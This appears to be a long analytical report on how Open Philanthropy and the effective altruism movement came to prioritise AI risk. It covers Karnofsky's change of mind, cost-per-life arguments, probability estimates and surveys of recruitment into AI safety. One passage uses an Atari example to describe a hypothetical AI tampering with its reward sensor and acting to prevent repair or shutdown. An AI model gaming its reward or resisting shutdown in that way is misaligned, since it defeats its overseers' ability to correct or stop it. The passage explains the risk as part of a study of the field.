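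In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought its message was very close to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell publicly agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. He came across no AI researcher who used his own argument about tools, so he doubted that it explained their earlier silence. Reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

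Technical progress weakened the tool argument further. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Karnofsky came to think this method might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that people would generally be able to inspect how an AI system reaches its answers, but he saw that they could not easily do this with deep neural networks.

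Much of this is evidence that experts had failed to offer good objections, which is weaker than a demonstration that the danger exists. It also depends on who was willing to talk. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its usual contacts for a conversation and spoke with 25. Karnofsky reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it thought might be highly sceptical declined. Most of those who talked had not spent much time on the question.

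His opinion of the movement changed as well. For years he had heard MIRI's supporters argue that its goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was infinitesimal. When he got to know key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, he found that they rarely argued this way. They expected to have to give positive reasons for thinking a probability was fairly high, though sometimes "fairly high" meant only "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". He wrote for Open Philanthropy that he had thought of AI risk as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, but now saw it as a major case in which they had been early to an important issue.

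Karnofsky acknowledged that his social circle had changed too, though he considered this a minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute. The three technical advisers he consulted most about when powerful AI might arrive were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) He listed an "echo chamber" among the risks of the new programme.

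Effective altruists and rationalists therefore made the original argument, and many of the people who discussed it with him came from those groups, but he says the reaction of outsiders to Bostrom's book moved him most. GiveWell was also one of the movement's founding organisations, so the case shows how an idea spread from one part of the movement to another, but not that it could persuade an unconnected funder.

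### Open Philanthropy's programme from 2016

The foundation began by defining what it was worried about. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One example would be AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs unaided, at about the cost of a human worker. The term is broader than AGI, since a system excellent at science but poor at everything else might qualify.

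He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10 percent or more. He was moderately confident of this, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1 percent or more. In the survey he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, the median AI researcher gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do most human professions by 2024. But he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and he relied more on long conversations with his three advisers, all early in their careers. He admitted that he could not document most of this. He wrote that the AI programme would probably have existed without the estimate, but with a lower priority.

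He was less alarmed about accidents, by which he meant an AI pursuing a harmful goal that nobody intended. His rough impression was that such a global catastrophe did not have "a high overall likelihood", because he expected people to take precautions. He also worried about deliberate misuse of powerful AI. He expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, and thought government regulation at that point would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive.

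The programme was cautious at first. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of research grants run by the Future of Life Institute, on condition that a panel of experts chose the recipients. In 2016 it committed mostly senior staff time, because few projects were ready for funding. Karnofsky planned to support technical research, policy analysis, existing organisations and fellowships that would bring more people into the field.

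This funding grew quickly, reaching $330 million by 2023 according to Campos and Schiff. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* gives a later, undated total of more than $450 million across over 320 grants. One large early grant went to OpenAI. The money trained young researchers and paid for conferences, academic work and new organisations, and some of it went to MIRI, which Karnofsky had declined to recommend in 2012. Campos and Schiff write that the importance of this funding is difficult to overstate. They also write that from about 2015 influence shifted from MIRI to people such as Karnofsky, Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to improve gradually and thought the safety problem was easier to solve than MIRI did. After ChatGPT's release, the foundation rapidly increased its grants for AI policy, the area where Karnofsky had been wariest.

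### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the programme rests on five premises: AGI may come this century, it may be misaligned, the loss would then be immense, extra work can make this less likely, and few other people are doing that work. The first three together make up what Open Philanthropy calls importance, and the last two correspond to what it calls tractability and neglectedness.

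Open Philanthropy's early review of the subject, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (also the title of Karnofsky's post), treated it as plausible that AI would be able to do many or all human cognitive tasks this century. A later report for Open Philanthropy put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8 percent. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that something that has never happened before will happen on the next try. After *n* failures the chance is 1/(*n* + 2), so after 60 years of failure the chance of success in the next year would be 1 in 62. The report applies the same idea to years, researchers' working time and computing power. Other assumptions that its author found plausible gave chances from 1 to 18 percent.

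Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached a much lower figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in a contest that Open Philanthropy held on such questions. They set a high bar, AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed to reach it. The product shrinks quickly as steps are added. Ten steps with a 60 percent chance each have a joint probability of about 0.6 percent. The result depends on whether AGI requires every step, and on how much success at one step makes the next one likelier. Even if they are right about 2043, AGI could still arrive later in the century, which is all the premise requires.

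Karnofsky's 2016 post uses a simple case to explain why a capable AI might be misaligned. DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari games by giving it the game score as its reward. A much more capable system, with access to the world outside the game, might find that it could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward. It would then get the highest possible score until someone repaired the sensor or switched the system off, so it would have a reason to prevent both. Tampering would maximise the reward its makers specified, but it isn't what they wanted. The behaviour might not appear in tests, because a weaker system with less access to the world could not manage it. The example shows how misalignment could happen but doesn't establish how often it would.

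If one grants that a misaligned AGI could kill everyone, the size of the loss is the least disputed premise. Karnofsky mainly doubted that anyone could do anything useful in advance. He had long believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early safety research would be irrelevant. He gave this less weight after he came to think there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years and researchers showed him problems to work on immediately, such as how to stop a system from tampering with its reward. Even if the research came to nothing, it would train people who could work on the problem later.

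In 2016 he knew of only a few organisations working to reduce the risk. Most had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. He worried that the publicity that had convinced him would also convince other funders, and that the cause would then no longer be neglected. The premise that the cause is neglected has weakened most since then. AI companies have their own safety teams and several governments run AI safety institutes, so an extra dollar probably makes less difference now than in 2016, unless the remaining work has grown faster than these efforts.

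The premises combine by multiplication. Let *N* be the number of people at risk, *p* the chance that misaligned AGI kills them all, *r* the fraction by which some extra spending reduces that chance, and *C* the amount spent. The spending saves *N* × *p* × *r* lives in expectation, so the cost per expected life saved is *C* / (*N* × *p* × *r*).

If misaligned AGI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. Spending $100 million to cut that risk by a thousandth, to 0.999 percent, would save 80,000 expected lives at $1,250 each. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the same spending would save 800 expected lives at $125,000 each. GiveWell has estimated that its best charities save a life for around $5,000, so AI safety is the more cost-effective choice only if the chance is above 1 in 400. A government would accept a higher cost per life, since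 even $125,000 is far below the $2 million that Posner used in his calculations about asteroids.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | $100 million removes a thousandth of the risk | $100 million removes a millionth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 per life | $125,000 per life |
| 1% | $1,250 per life | $1.25 million per life |
| 1 in 10,000 | $125,000 per life | $125 million per life |

### Objections and replies

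Yudkowsky named a puzzle about calculations like this one "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to use magical powers to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number big enough to outweigh the doubt, so someone who simply multiplies the number of deaths by their probability will hand over the money. Karnofsky thought the "infinitesimal chance" argument for donating to MIRI rested on the same mistake. He noted in 2012 that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the institute also rejected the argument.

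He had already explained his objection to it in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argued that a rough estimate is weak evidence, so a donor should combine it with prior expectations and give each a weight that shrinks as its uncertainty grows. Suppose that a typical grant does 1 unit of good, give or take 1, and that a speculative calculation for an unusual grant gives 1,000 units, give or take 1,000. If both follow a bell curve, the prior expectation gets a million times as much weight as the calculation, and the combined estimate is about 1.001 units, barely more than for a typical grant.

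This answer depends on the bell curve, under which a grant a thousand times better than usual is practically impossible from the start. Karnofsky later studied the history of philanthropy and was surprised by how many enormous successes he found. Open Philanthropy adopted "hits-based giving", which accepts many failures for a few such successes. A donor who believes such successes happen should give a speculative estimate more weight than the 2011 post recommends, but still not take it at face value.

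The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that 1 percent is not a tiny probability. People buy insurance and governments build flood defences against less likely events. This is a good reply for the risk as a whole, but a single donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe is still tiny. In the example, $100 million has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it, so a gift of $1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 10 billion. Defenders can point out that voters in a large country also act on a tiny chance of changing the result. But voters know that somebody will win the election and that their ballot counts for the side they chose, whereas a donor to AI safety can't be sure that the danger is real or that the gift will reduce it.

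Another objection is that these probabilities are made up. Engineers could estimate the risk to New Orleans from records of past floods, but no such records exist for AGI. The 1 to 18 percent range in Open Philanthropy's report shows how much the estimates depend on judgement even within one method, and some critics think the field's methods are unsound altogether. Supporters reply that declining to give a number doesn't avoid the question, because a funder who spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if *p* or *r* were very low. It can also be easier to judge whether a probability is above a threshold than to estimate it, and the donor in the example needs to decide only whether *p* is above 1 in 400. This is a reasonable way to handle an uncertain *p*, but it assumes a value for *r*.

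Nobody has a good way to estimate *r*. As with any other precaution, success is hard to recognise, and failure would leave no second attempt. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental campaigns, which can measure water quality or carbon dioxide. They add that funders have to rely on indirect signs of success, and that people choose those signs to fit the strategy they already believe in. This uncertainty matters because moving *r* from a thousandth to a millionth in the table makes every life saved a thousand times as expensive. *r* may not even be positive, since money meant for safety can speed up AI development. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that if MIRI's work had any effect on the risk, it would increase it. He later replied that funders should support a growing field and choose work that would be useful in many scenarios. That approach makes a positive effect more likely but does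 not establish how large it is.

Whether the argument needs longtermism depends on the probability used and on when AGI arrives. The worked example counts only the 8 billion people alive today, and at 1 percent the cost per life saved is lower than for GiveWell's best charities. At 1 in 10,000, it is lower only if future people count as well. Counting a hundred future people for each living one reduces the cost from $125,000 to a little over $1,200 a life. Some longtermists expect vastly more future people, which makes the argument look more like Pascal's mugging, because an enormous number of people can make up for almost any probability, however small. If AGI arrives in 2090, most of the people it would kill have not been born yet, so anyone who cares only about people alive now has to believe that AGI could come fairly soon to accept the argument.

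Karnofsky did not base his case on the far future. The people who introduced him to AI risk also showed him Bostrom's argument that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should just minimise existential risk, but he thought it drew a very unusual conclusion from a few pages of simple logic. Early in 2014, in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, he said that being interested in global catastrophic risks was "the right answer", and that he did not want to single out existential ones. He later gave more weight to the long run in essays on his blog, Cold Takes, arguing that this may be the most important century in history because humanity might eventually spread through the galaxy.

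### Was it ever a low-probability risk?

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy was interested in "low-probability, high-potential-impact scenarios", and Nathan and Hyams described effective altruists' view of misaligned AGI in similar words. Several well-known estimates are too high to count as low-probability. Toby Ord gave one in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, gave his estimate at an Axios event in September 2025. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The table also includes the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of national security practitioners.

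| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Global catastrophe from an AI accident | Not stated | No figure; not high overall |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 100 years | 1 in 10 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | Not stated | Median 5% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" with AI | Not stated | 25% |
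| Security practitioners, 2026 | Extinction from AI | 50 years | Below 1% for a majority |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Above 10% |

These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. Ord's estimate and the researchers' survey include a world where AI holds power permanently and people survive, but the security survey does not, and Amodei's phrase could cover almost anything bad. Wording matters even within one survey. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 percent. Ord and Hubinger also study such dangers for a living, and people who think a risk is high are more likely to choose that work. But self-selection cannot easily explain the researchers' 5 percent median, since most of them worked on AI in general and not on its safety.

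Ord's 1 in 10 over a century is about 0.1 percent a year, a third of the rate the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated for the flood in New Orleans. Hubinger's figure is at least 1 percent a year, about three times the Corps's estimate. He gave it as a personal view. He considered current models low-risk, so most of the danger he had in mind would come from more capable systems.

"Low-probability" therefore fairly describes what most security practitioners believe about extinction from AI and what Karnofsky wrote about accidents in 2016, but not the views of Ord in 2020 or Hubinger in 2026. Many of the movement's leading figures never thought the probability was low, so the movement has not always relied on enormous stakes to justify working on an unlikely danger. The label also suited people who wanted to sound moderate, because their listeners had to accept only that the danger was possible.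 Officials who dismissed the risk as improbable and effective altruists who called it improbable but important may have had quite different probabilities in mind.

### How members' priorities moved

Effective altruists as a whole apparently came to AI more slowly than their leaders did. In 2015 AI risk dominated discussion at EA Global, the movement's main conference, where Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI sat on the most prominent panel. Yet according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, global health and poverty dominated the early rounds of the EA Survey, which began polling people in the movement in the mid-2010s.

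By 2019 many members had followed. Rethink Priorities found that 42 percent of respondents to that year's survey had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty and 54 percent had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, in each case nearly a quarter of all respondents. More involved members tended to give higher priority to longtermist causes and lower priority to poverty. Involvement may have changed their minds, or people who cared less about AI and other long-term risks may have drifted away.

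In 2022 global poverty and AI risk were rated highest, with biosecurity close behind. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* again shows AI risk and global health at the top, with ratings for AI risk and animal welfare both up since the previous survey. Highly engaged respondents rated AI risk higher than less engaged ones did. But for each cause in the 2024 survey, including mental health and climate change, at least half of respondents thought it deserved significant resources or more.

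The order of events suggests that leaders and funders influenced the members, but doesn't prove it. AI improved enormously between 2015 and 2024, and someone who had never heard of Karnofsky might have given AI risk a higher priority for that reason alone. The surveys also reach only people who still identify with the movement and choose to answer. Someone who left because of the growing emphasis on AI would not appear in them, so the surveys probably overstate how far individual members changed their minds.

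## What led people into the work: two funder surveys

Open Philanthropy funded work on misaligned AGI and programmes to recruit people to do it. In 2020 and 2023 it asked hundreds of people in or near the field what had led them there. Their answers are the most detailed evidence of how much effective altruists and rationalists influenced who works on catastrophic risk. But Open Philanthropy ran the surveys partly to judge its own grants, and it or its grantees had picked most of the respondents.

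### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the EA community, ran the first survey between September and November 2020. They wanted people who did, or were interested in, the work that the foundation's longtermist staff considered most important, which in practice mostly meant AI risk, biosecurity and enlarging the movement. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to recommend people with especially promising careers. As a rough test, an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Rose and Zabel invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 replies to a questionnaire that took about three hours.

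They also looked for people who knew enough about EA or related ideas, or were close enough to someone in the community, that the questions would not seem strange. Officials with no contact with EA were therefore unlikely to be invited, so the survey is poor evidence of how much of the field came through EA. It is better evidence of which parts of the movement mattered to people already close to it.

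The questionnaire first asked respondents, without naming any organisation, to brainstorm what had increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and then to pick the four most important factors. Next they saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places connected with EA or rationality, and marked how far each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave an item 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", which each person could choose for up to three items. The matching answers for hindrance scored −1, −3 and −10. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Open Philanthropy averaged the two scores, giving the item 1 point. Finally, respondents named the three items on the list that had helped them most.

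Organisations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit given to the 34 items, writings 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion forums 10 to 20 percent. Answers to the opening question also covered direct contact, such as a conversation with a friend or mentor. In those answers, organisations received about 40 percent of the credit, specific people 30 percent, writings 15 percent, and groups and forums 10 percent.

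These shares cover only the answers that named specific people or items on the list, which were about 38 percent of the 867 top factors respondents gave. The organisations' 40 percent is therefore roughly 15 percent of all the factors. If vaguer answers such as "EA community" are included, between 45 and 50 percent of the factors clearly had to do with EA or neighbouring ideas. Although respondents were selected for their closeness to the movement, about half of the factors they gave were other things, such as "inherent altruism" and "my mom".

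No single programme dominated. The best items scored about 40 times as many points as the worst, and none got more than 10 percent of the total. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest. The items that did well on most measures were the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences; local and university EA groups; the Future of Humanity Institute; and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, did well on only some measures. Rose found that items associated with the rationality community tended to draw more negative reactions than the others, although some still had a large positive total.

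Respondents first heard of EA or neighbouring ideas at an average age of 20, and 9 percent had heard of them by 16. On average, they said the best age to have heard of them was 16. Open Philanthropy noted that people may want to look like ideal effective altruists who were always sympathetic, or may remember their younger selves as thinking more like they do now. Rose still took the answers as encouragement for high school outreach.

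Respondents mentioned 66 EA groups, but a few received most of the credit. According to Open Philanthropy, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 percent of the points that went to groups of any kind. Their share rose to 53 percent when Open Philanthropy weighted each respondent by its advisers' guess at how much good that person's career would do. These groups were older than many others, and a fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited. The weights also made the results depend partly on the funder's own judgement. OpenAI ranked much higher with the weights than without them because its employees tended to have high weights and to say their employer had helped them.

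### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023 with 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, published the main results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her team funds much of what the survey covered. Respondents named the four influences most important to their current careers, without a list to choose from, and 60 percent named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

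| Influence | Share of respondents who named it in their top four |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and its regional conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Writing by the philosopher Will MacAskill | 5% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Singer's writing | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Ord's writing | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |

The 60 percent figure partly measures how widely the team gave its money. If one funder supports most of the routes into a field, most people who enter will have used something it paid for, whether or not the money changed what they did. Bergal adds that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that respondents may have thought first of programmes the team funded because they knew who was asking.

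Other results suggest that this last effect can be large. In 2020 Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents worked from the list of 34 items, but 13th or 15th in their open answers. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61 percent called it the most influential EA resource for their careers. A year later, only a fifth of the funder's respondents put 80,000 Hours in their top four. Its users had more reason to credit it than other people did, so bias does not explain the whole gap.

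The rationality community influenced people mostly through reading. Bergal also published nine career stories, and two of them, from the AI researcher Neel Nanda and the fellowship director Ryan Kidd, feature *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by Yudkowsky that both read as teenagers. Kidd did not expect AGI soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. The two movements influenced him one after the other, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them in a survey that asks about each influence separately.

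### From a reading group to a job in governance

Students who end up in the field tend to go through several of these programmes, though few go through all of them. Many start in a reading group, where they discuss AI risk or effective altruism every week and get to know the other members. Adam Kaufman joined one run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, made most of his close friends there, and went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks he probably needed to be around people planning such careers before he would seriously consider one.

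Career advice can then turn an interest into a plan. Nanda expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague". In a call with 80,000 Hours, he learned that he could try the work without deciding whether to do it for life, and he got introductions to people already doing it. Students meet more of these people at workshops and conferences. Bergal guesses that meeting others at the same stage makes a career change feel like a real possibility to someone who had only read about the subject online.

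A fellowship comes next, usually a few months of supervised work among other newcomers. It gives an applicant something to show an employer and a network to ask about openings. Some policy fellowships place people in government offices.

Catherine Brewer took nearly all of these steps on the way to a job in AI governance. Brewer found 80,000 Hours through an internet search before university, then read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. Brewer helped run events for Oxford's EA group, made friends there who cared about AI safety, and became interested in the subject by arguing with them. Someone from the group suggested a summer fellowship now called ERA. Brewer then did a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and found it even more useful because it left time to meet people and learn what they were working on. Brewer applied to Open Philanthropy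 on graduating and now helps make its AI governance grants. Open Philanthropy's programme thus recruited Brewer from a path it had funded, and Bergal chose the story as an example of success.

### How many went into governance

Neither survey gives a good count of people working on governance. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for, not by the jobs they held. Policy, AI policy and technical AI work each had a category, but many respondents were young and hard to place. About 15 percent had clear interests in two or more areas, so Rose had to pick a category for them. The shares of credit described above are for all respondents together. Bergal mentions policy staff among the 2023 respondents but doesn't say how many there were. Only one of her nine stories, Brewer's, leads to a job in governance.

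In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Some of the researchers presumably study governance, so these figures don't cleanly separate technical work from governance work. Still, a finding about what leads people into AI safety may mostly describe technical researchers, who may have taken a different path from a congressional aide or a treaty lawyer.

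### What a comparison with rejected applicants would add

The surveys record what people remember as important, which can differ a good deal from counterfactual influence. Brewer guesses that having people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety led to taking it seriously "like six months or something" sooner. Julian Hazell, who also works on AI governance at the funder, credits a career grant and the GovAI fellowship, but thinks he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless". Influences like these would appear in a survey as major, though by these accounts they mostly got people into the work sooner.

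Like the EA Survey, the funder's surveys miss people who left. Rose describes the 2020 results as mainly data about success stories, with very little on people who started towards this work and gave up. If a university group persuades one student and puts off three, the results include only the student who was persuaded.

Data on rejected applicants could supply much of the missing evidence. If a fellowship ranks its applicants and takes the top 40, the last 20 it accepts and the first 20 it rejects should be about equally able and keen. If 16 of those accepted and 12 of those rejected work on catastrophic risk five years later, the fellowship has raised the rate from 60 to 80 percent and accounts for about 4 of the 16 careers. A survey of the accepted group alone would find 16 successes, and many of the 16 might sincerely say that the fellowship had been decisive. With groups this small,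 the difference could easily be chance, so a programme would have to combine several years of applicants. A lottery among borderline candidates would be more reliable, because the two groups would no longer differ systematically in anything the selectors had noticed.

A comparison like this measures the value of one fellowship, not of fellowships in general, because many rejected applicants will get into another. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers more than 600 current fellows and alumni of nine programmes, including GovAI and ERA. Over 10 percent of them did a second fellowship, and among fellows of ERA and the Talos Network, almost a third did. Preliminary results suggest that around 80 percent of alumni still work in AI safety. But programmes pick people who already want these careers, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how high the rate would have been without the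 fellowships.

Comparison groups would not be hard to find, as *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) describes far more applicants than places. Yet *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), an audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial. Those that discussed counterfactuals relied on asking participants. The audit puts total spending on such programmes at $70 million or more. It also acknowledges that the programmes are small and fast-moving, and that the people who run them generally have no training in evaluation.

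80,000 Hours sent its 2022 user survey to some people it had turned down for career advice, but its summary of the results does not report their answers separately. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, published by Yale's student group about its own student fellowship, comes closer to a test. The organisers knew of perhaps three rejected applicants who later became involved in the group, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. This is weak evidence of a large effect, because in some rounds the group had rejected hardly anyone, and involvement in one student group is a narrow outcome. A rejected student could have gone into biosecurity without the organisers hearing of it. If application scores really are poor predictors of who stays involved, Yale's borderline applicants would make a good comparison group.

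### Why the funder still spends on recruitment

The capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, nearly half of what Open Philanthropy had spent on all kinds of AI risk by 2023. The team has 11 staff, a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. Its remit covers global catastrophic risks in general, but it now works mostly on AI.

Bergal's case for this spending rests on what she calls the multiplier effect. If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on a problem for the rest of their career, instead of working on it yourself for that time, and the friend agrees, you give up very little and almost double what you would have contributed alone. The argument works only if such people can be persuaded at a reasonable cost, and she uses the surveys as evidence that they can. It therefore has the same weakness as the surveys, because persuading a friend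 who would have joined anyway adds nothing.

80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot Impact, which has taught AI safety courses since 2021 and has a staff of seven. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those people only about 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10 percent is an assumption chosen to sound modest, and at 1 percent the total would be about ten careers. Ten careers of forty years each would still add up to many times the work the seven staff have put in. But if AGI arrives around 2030, a new recruit has only a few years to help, and the staff might have done nearly as much by working on the problem directly.

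Readers of Bergal's post raised the same difficulty. One expected that perhaps half of the people who started on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and thought recruiters should therefore pay less attention to beginners. This reader agreed that the argument applies much less to policy and communications. Another reader pointed out that some students do useful work within a year of getting involved, which would make recruitment worthwhile even on short timelines.

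A more serious objection is that recruitment may increase the danger. One reader argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that if these companies count, the whole effort has probably done more harm than good. The reply was that anyone who counts the companies must also count the movement that warned about them, and that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less understanding. Neither side can observe what would have happened without it. A reader who runs MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on making AI more capable. Whether that ratio is good enough depends on how much harm one capabilities researcher does compared with the good one safety researcher does, which the readers also disagreed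 about.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

80,000 Hours was the second most frequently named influence in the 2023 survey. In March 2025 its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would put its effort into that one cause. The organisation thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030, and believed that people could still influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, so the change affected articles and podcasts more than one-to-one advice. Older material on other subjects stayed online, and the job board kept listing jobs in other areas, but with a higher bar for inclusion.

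It also said that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and do less to build the EA community, and it accepted that those areas would become more neglected as a result. It suggested that somebody else might set up a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security, though it would still cover biosecurity where AI affects it. Its audience had broader interests. When users were asked in 2022 to tick every problem they considered among the most pressing, 59 percent chose AI safety and policy, 46 percent chose biological risks and 36 percent chose nuclear weapons.

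In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a post on the EA Forum, a newcomer to the movement thought the change might be justified but was wary of how little say the community had had in it. 80,000 Hours had no legal duty to give the community a vote, but many people treated it as a neutral first stop for choosing a cause, and it was now choosing for them. It was also reaching more people. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that by its September review, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on its content as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. A student who might once have come to the site undecided between pandemics, nuclear war and AI will now mostly read and watch material about AI. This is a clear case of an EA organisation deciding which risk newcomers hear about first, although nobody has measured how many careers it has redirected.

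### Newcomers without effective altruism

The surveys describe a route into the work, through effective altruism, that may be becoming less important. The 2023 answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Bergal writes that many more people used to reach AI safety through effective altruism and that it is now more common to encounter it directly, though this is her impression and she gives no figures. The growth of the field makes her impression plausible. 80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand by 2025, and attributes part of the increase to general interest in large language models.

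People who enter the field without going through EA may still have been influenced by its money or ideas. Bergal's examples of recent material that reaches wide audiences include *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and AI in Context, a video series made by 80,000 Hours. Her team funds BlueDot's courses and MATS. A student could watch the videos, take a course and win a fellowship without meeting anyone who uses the term "effective altruism". A survey of EA membership alone would miss this influence. On the other hand, someone already worried because of ChatGPT might take the same course and credit it with a decision they had largely made beforehand.

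The people already in the movement are a fairly narrow group. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites the 2024 EA Survey, in which 68.8 percent of respondents were male, 75 percent were white and 70 percent leaned left politically. Their average age was 32.4. Respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey were similar, with 66 percent men and 72 percent white.

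The funder's respondents in 2020 came from an even narrower group. Forty-four percent had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15 percent in the 2019 EA Survey, and 39 percent had a doctorate or were working towards one. Recruiters had concentrated on those universities, but the advisers who judged which careers looked promising may also have been more likely to know people from them. If the funder spends more at Oxford or Harvard because of these results, it will find more promising people there next time, even if there were equally good people elsewhere.

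The political leaning could matter more for governance than for technical research, because people who work on policy need allies in every party. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the field has slowed political coordination by associating AI safety with liberal politics. It responds that these critics can still support the parts of the work they consider useful.

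## Lawyers who work on existential risk

Surveys of career influences show what drew people into the field, but not how they then decide what to work on. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, spent three years studying that question among lawyers and other legal advocates who try to reduce existential risk. He published the results as *Existential Advocacy* (2024) in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*.

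### Who took part

Bliss centred the study on the Legal Priorities Project, which students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School founded in 2020. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school two years earlier. Bliss called the project the only legal organisation in the world focused on existential risk. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, he observed 59 of its online meetings and read its internal documents. About 12 people came to its all-hands meetings.

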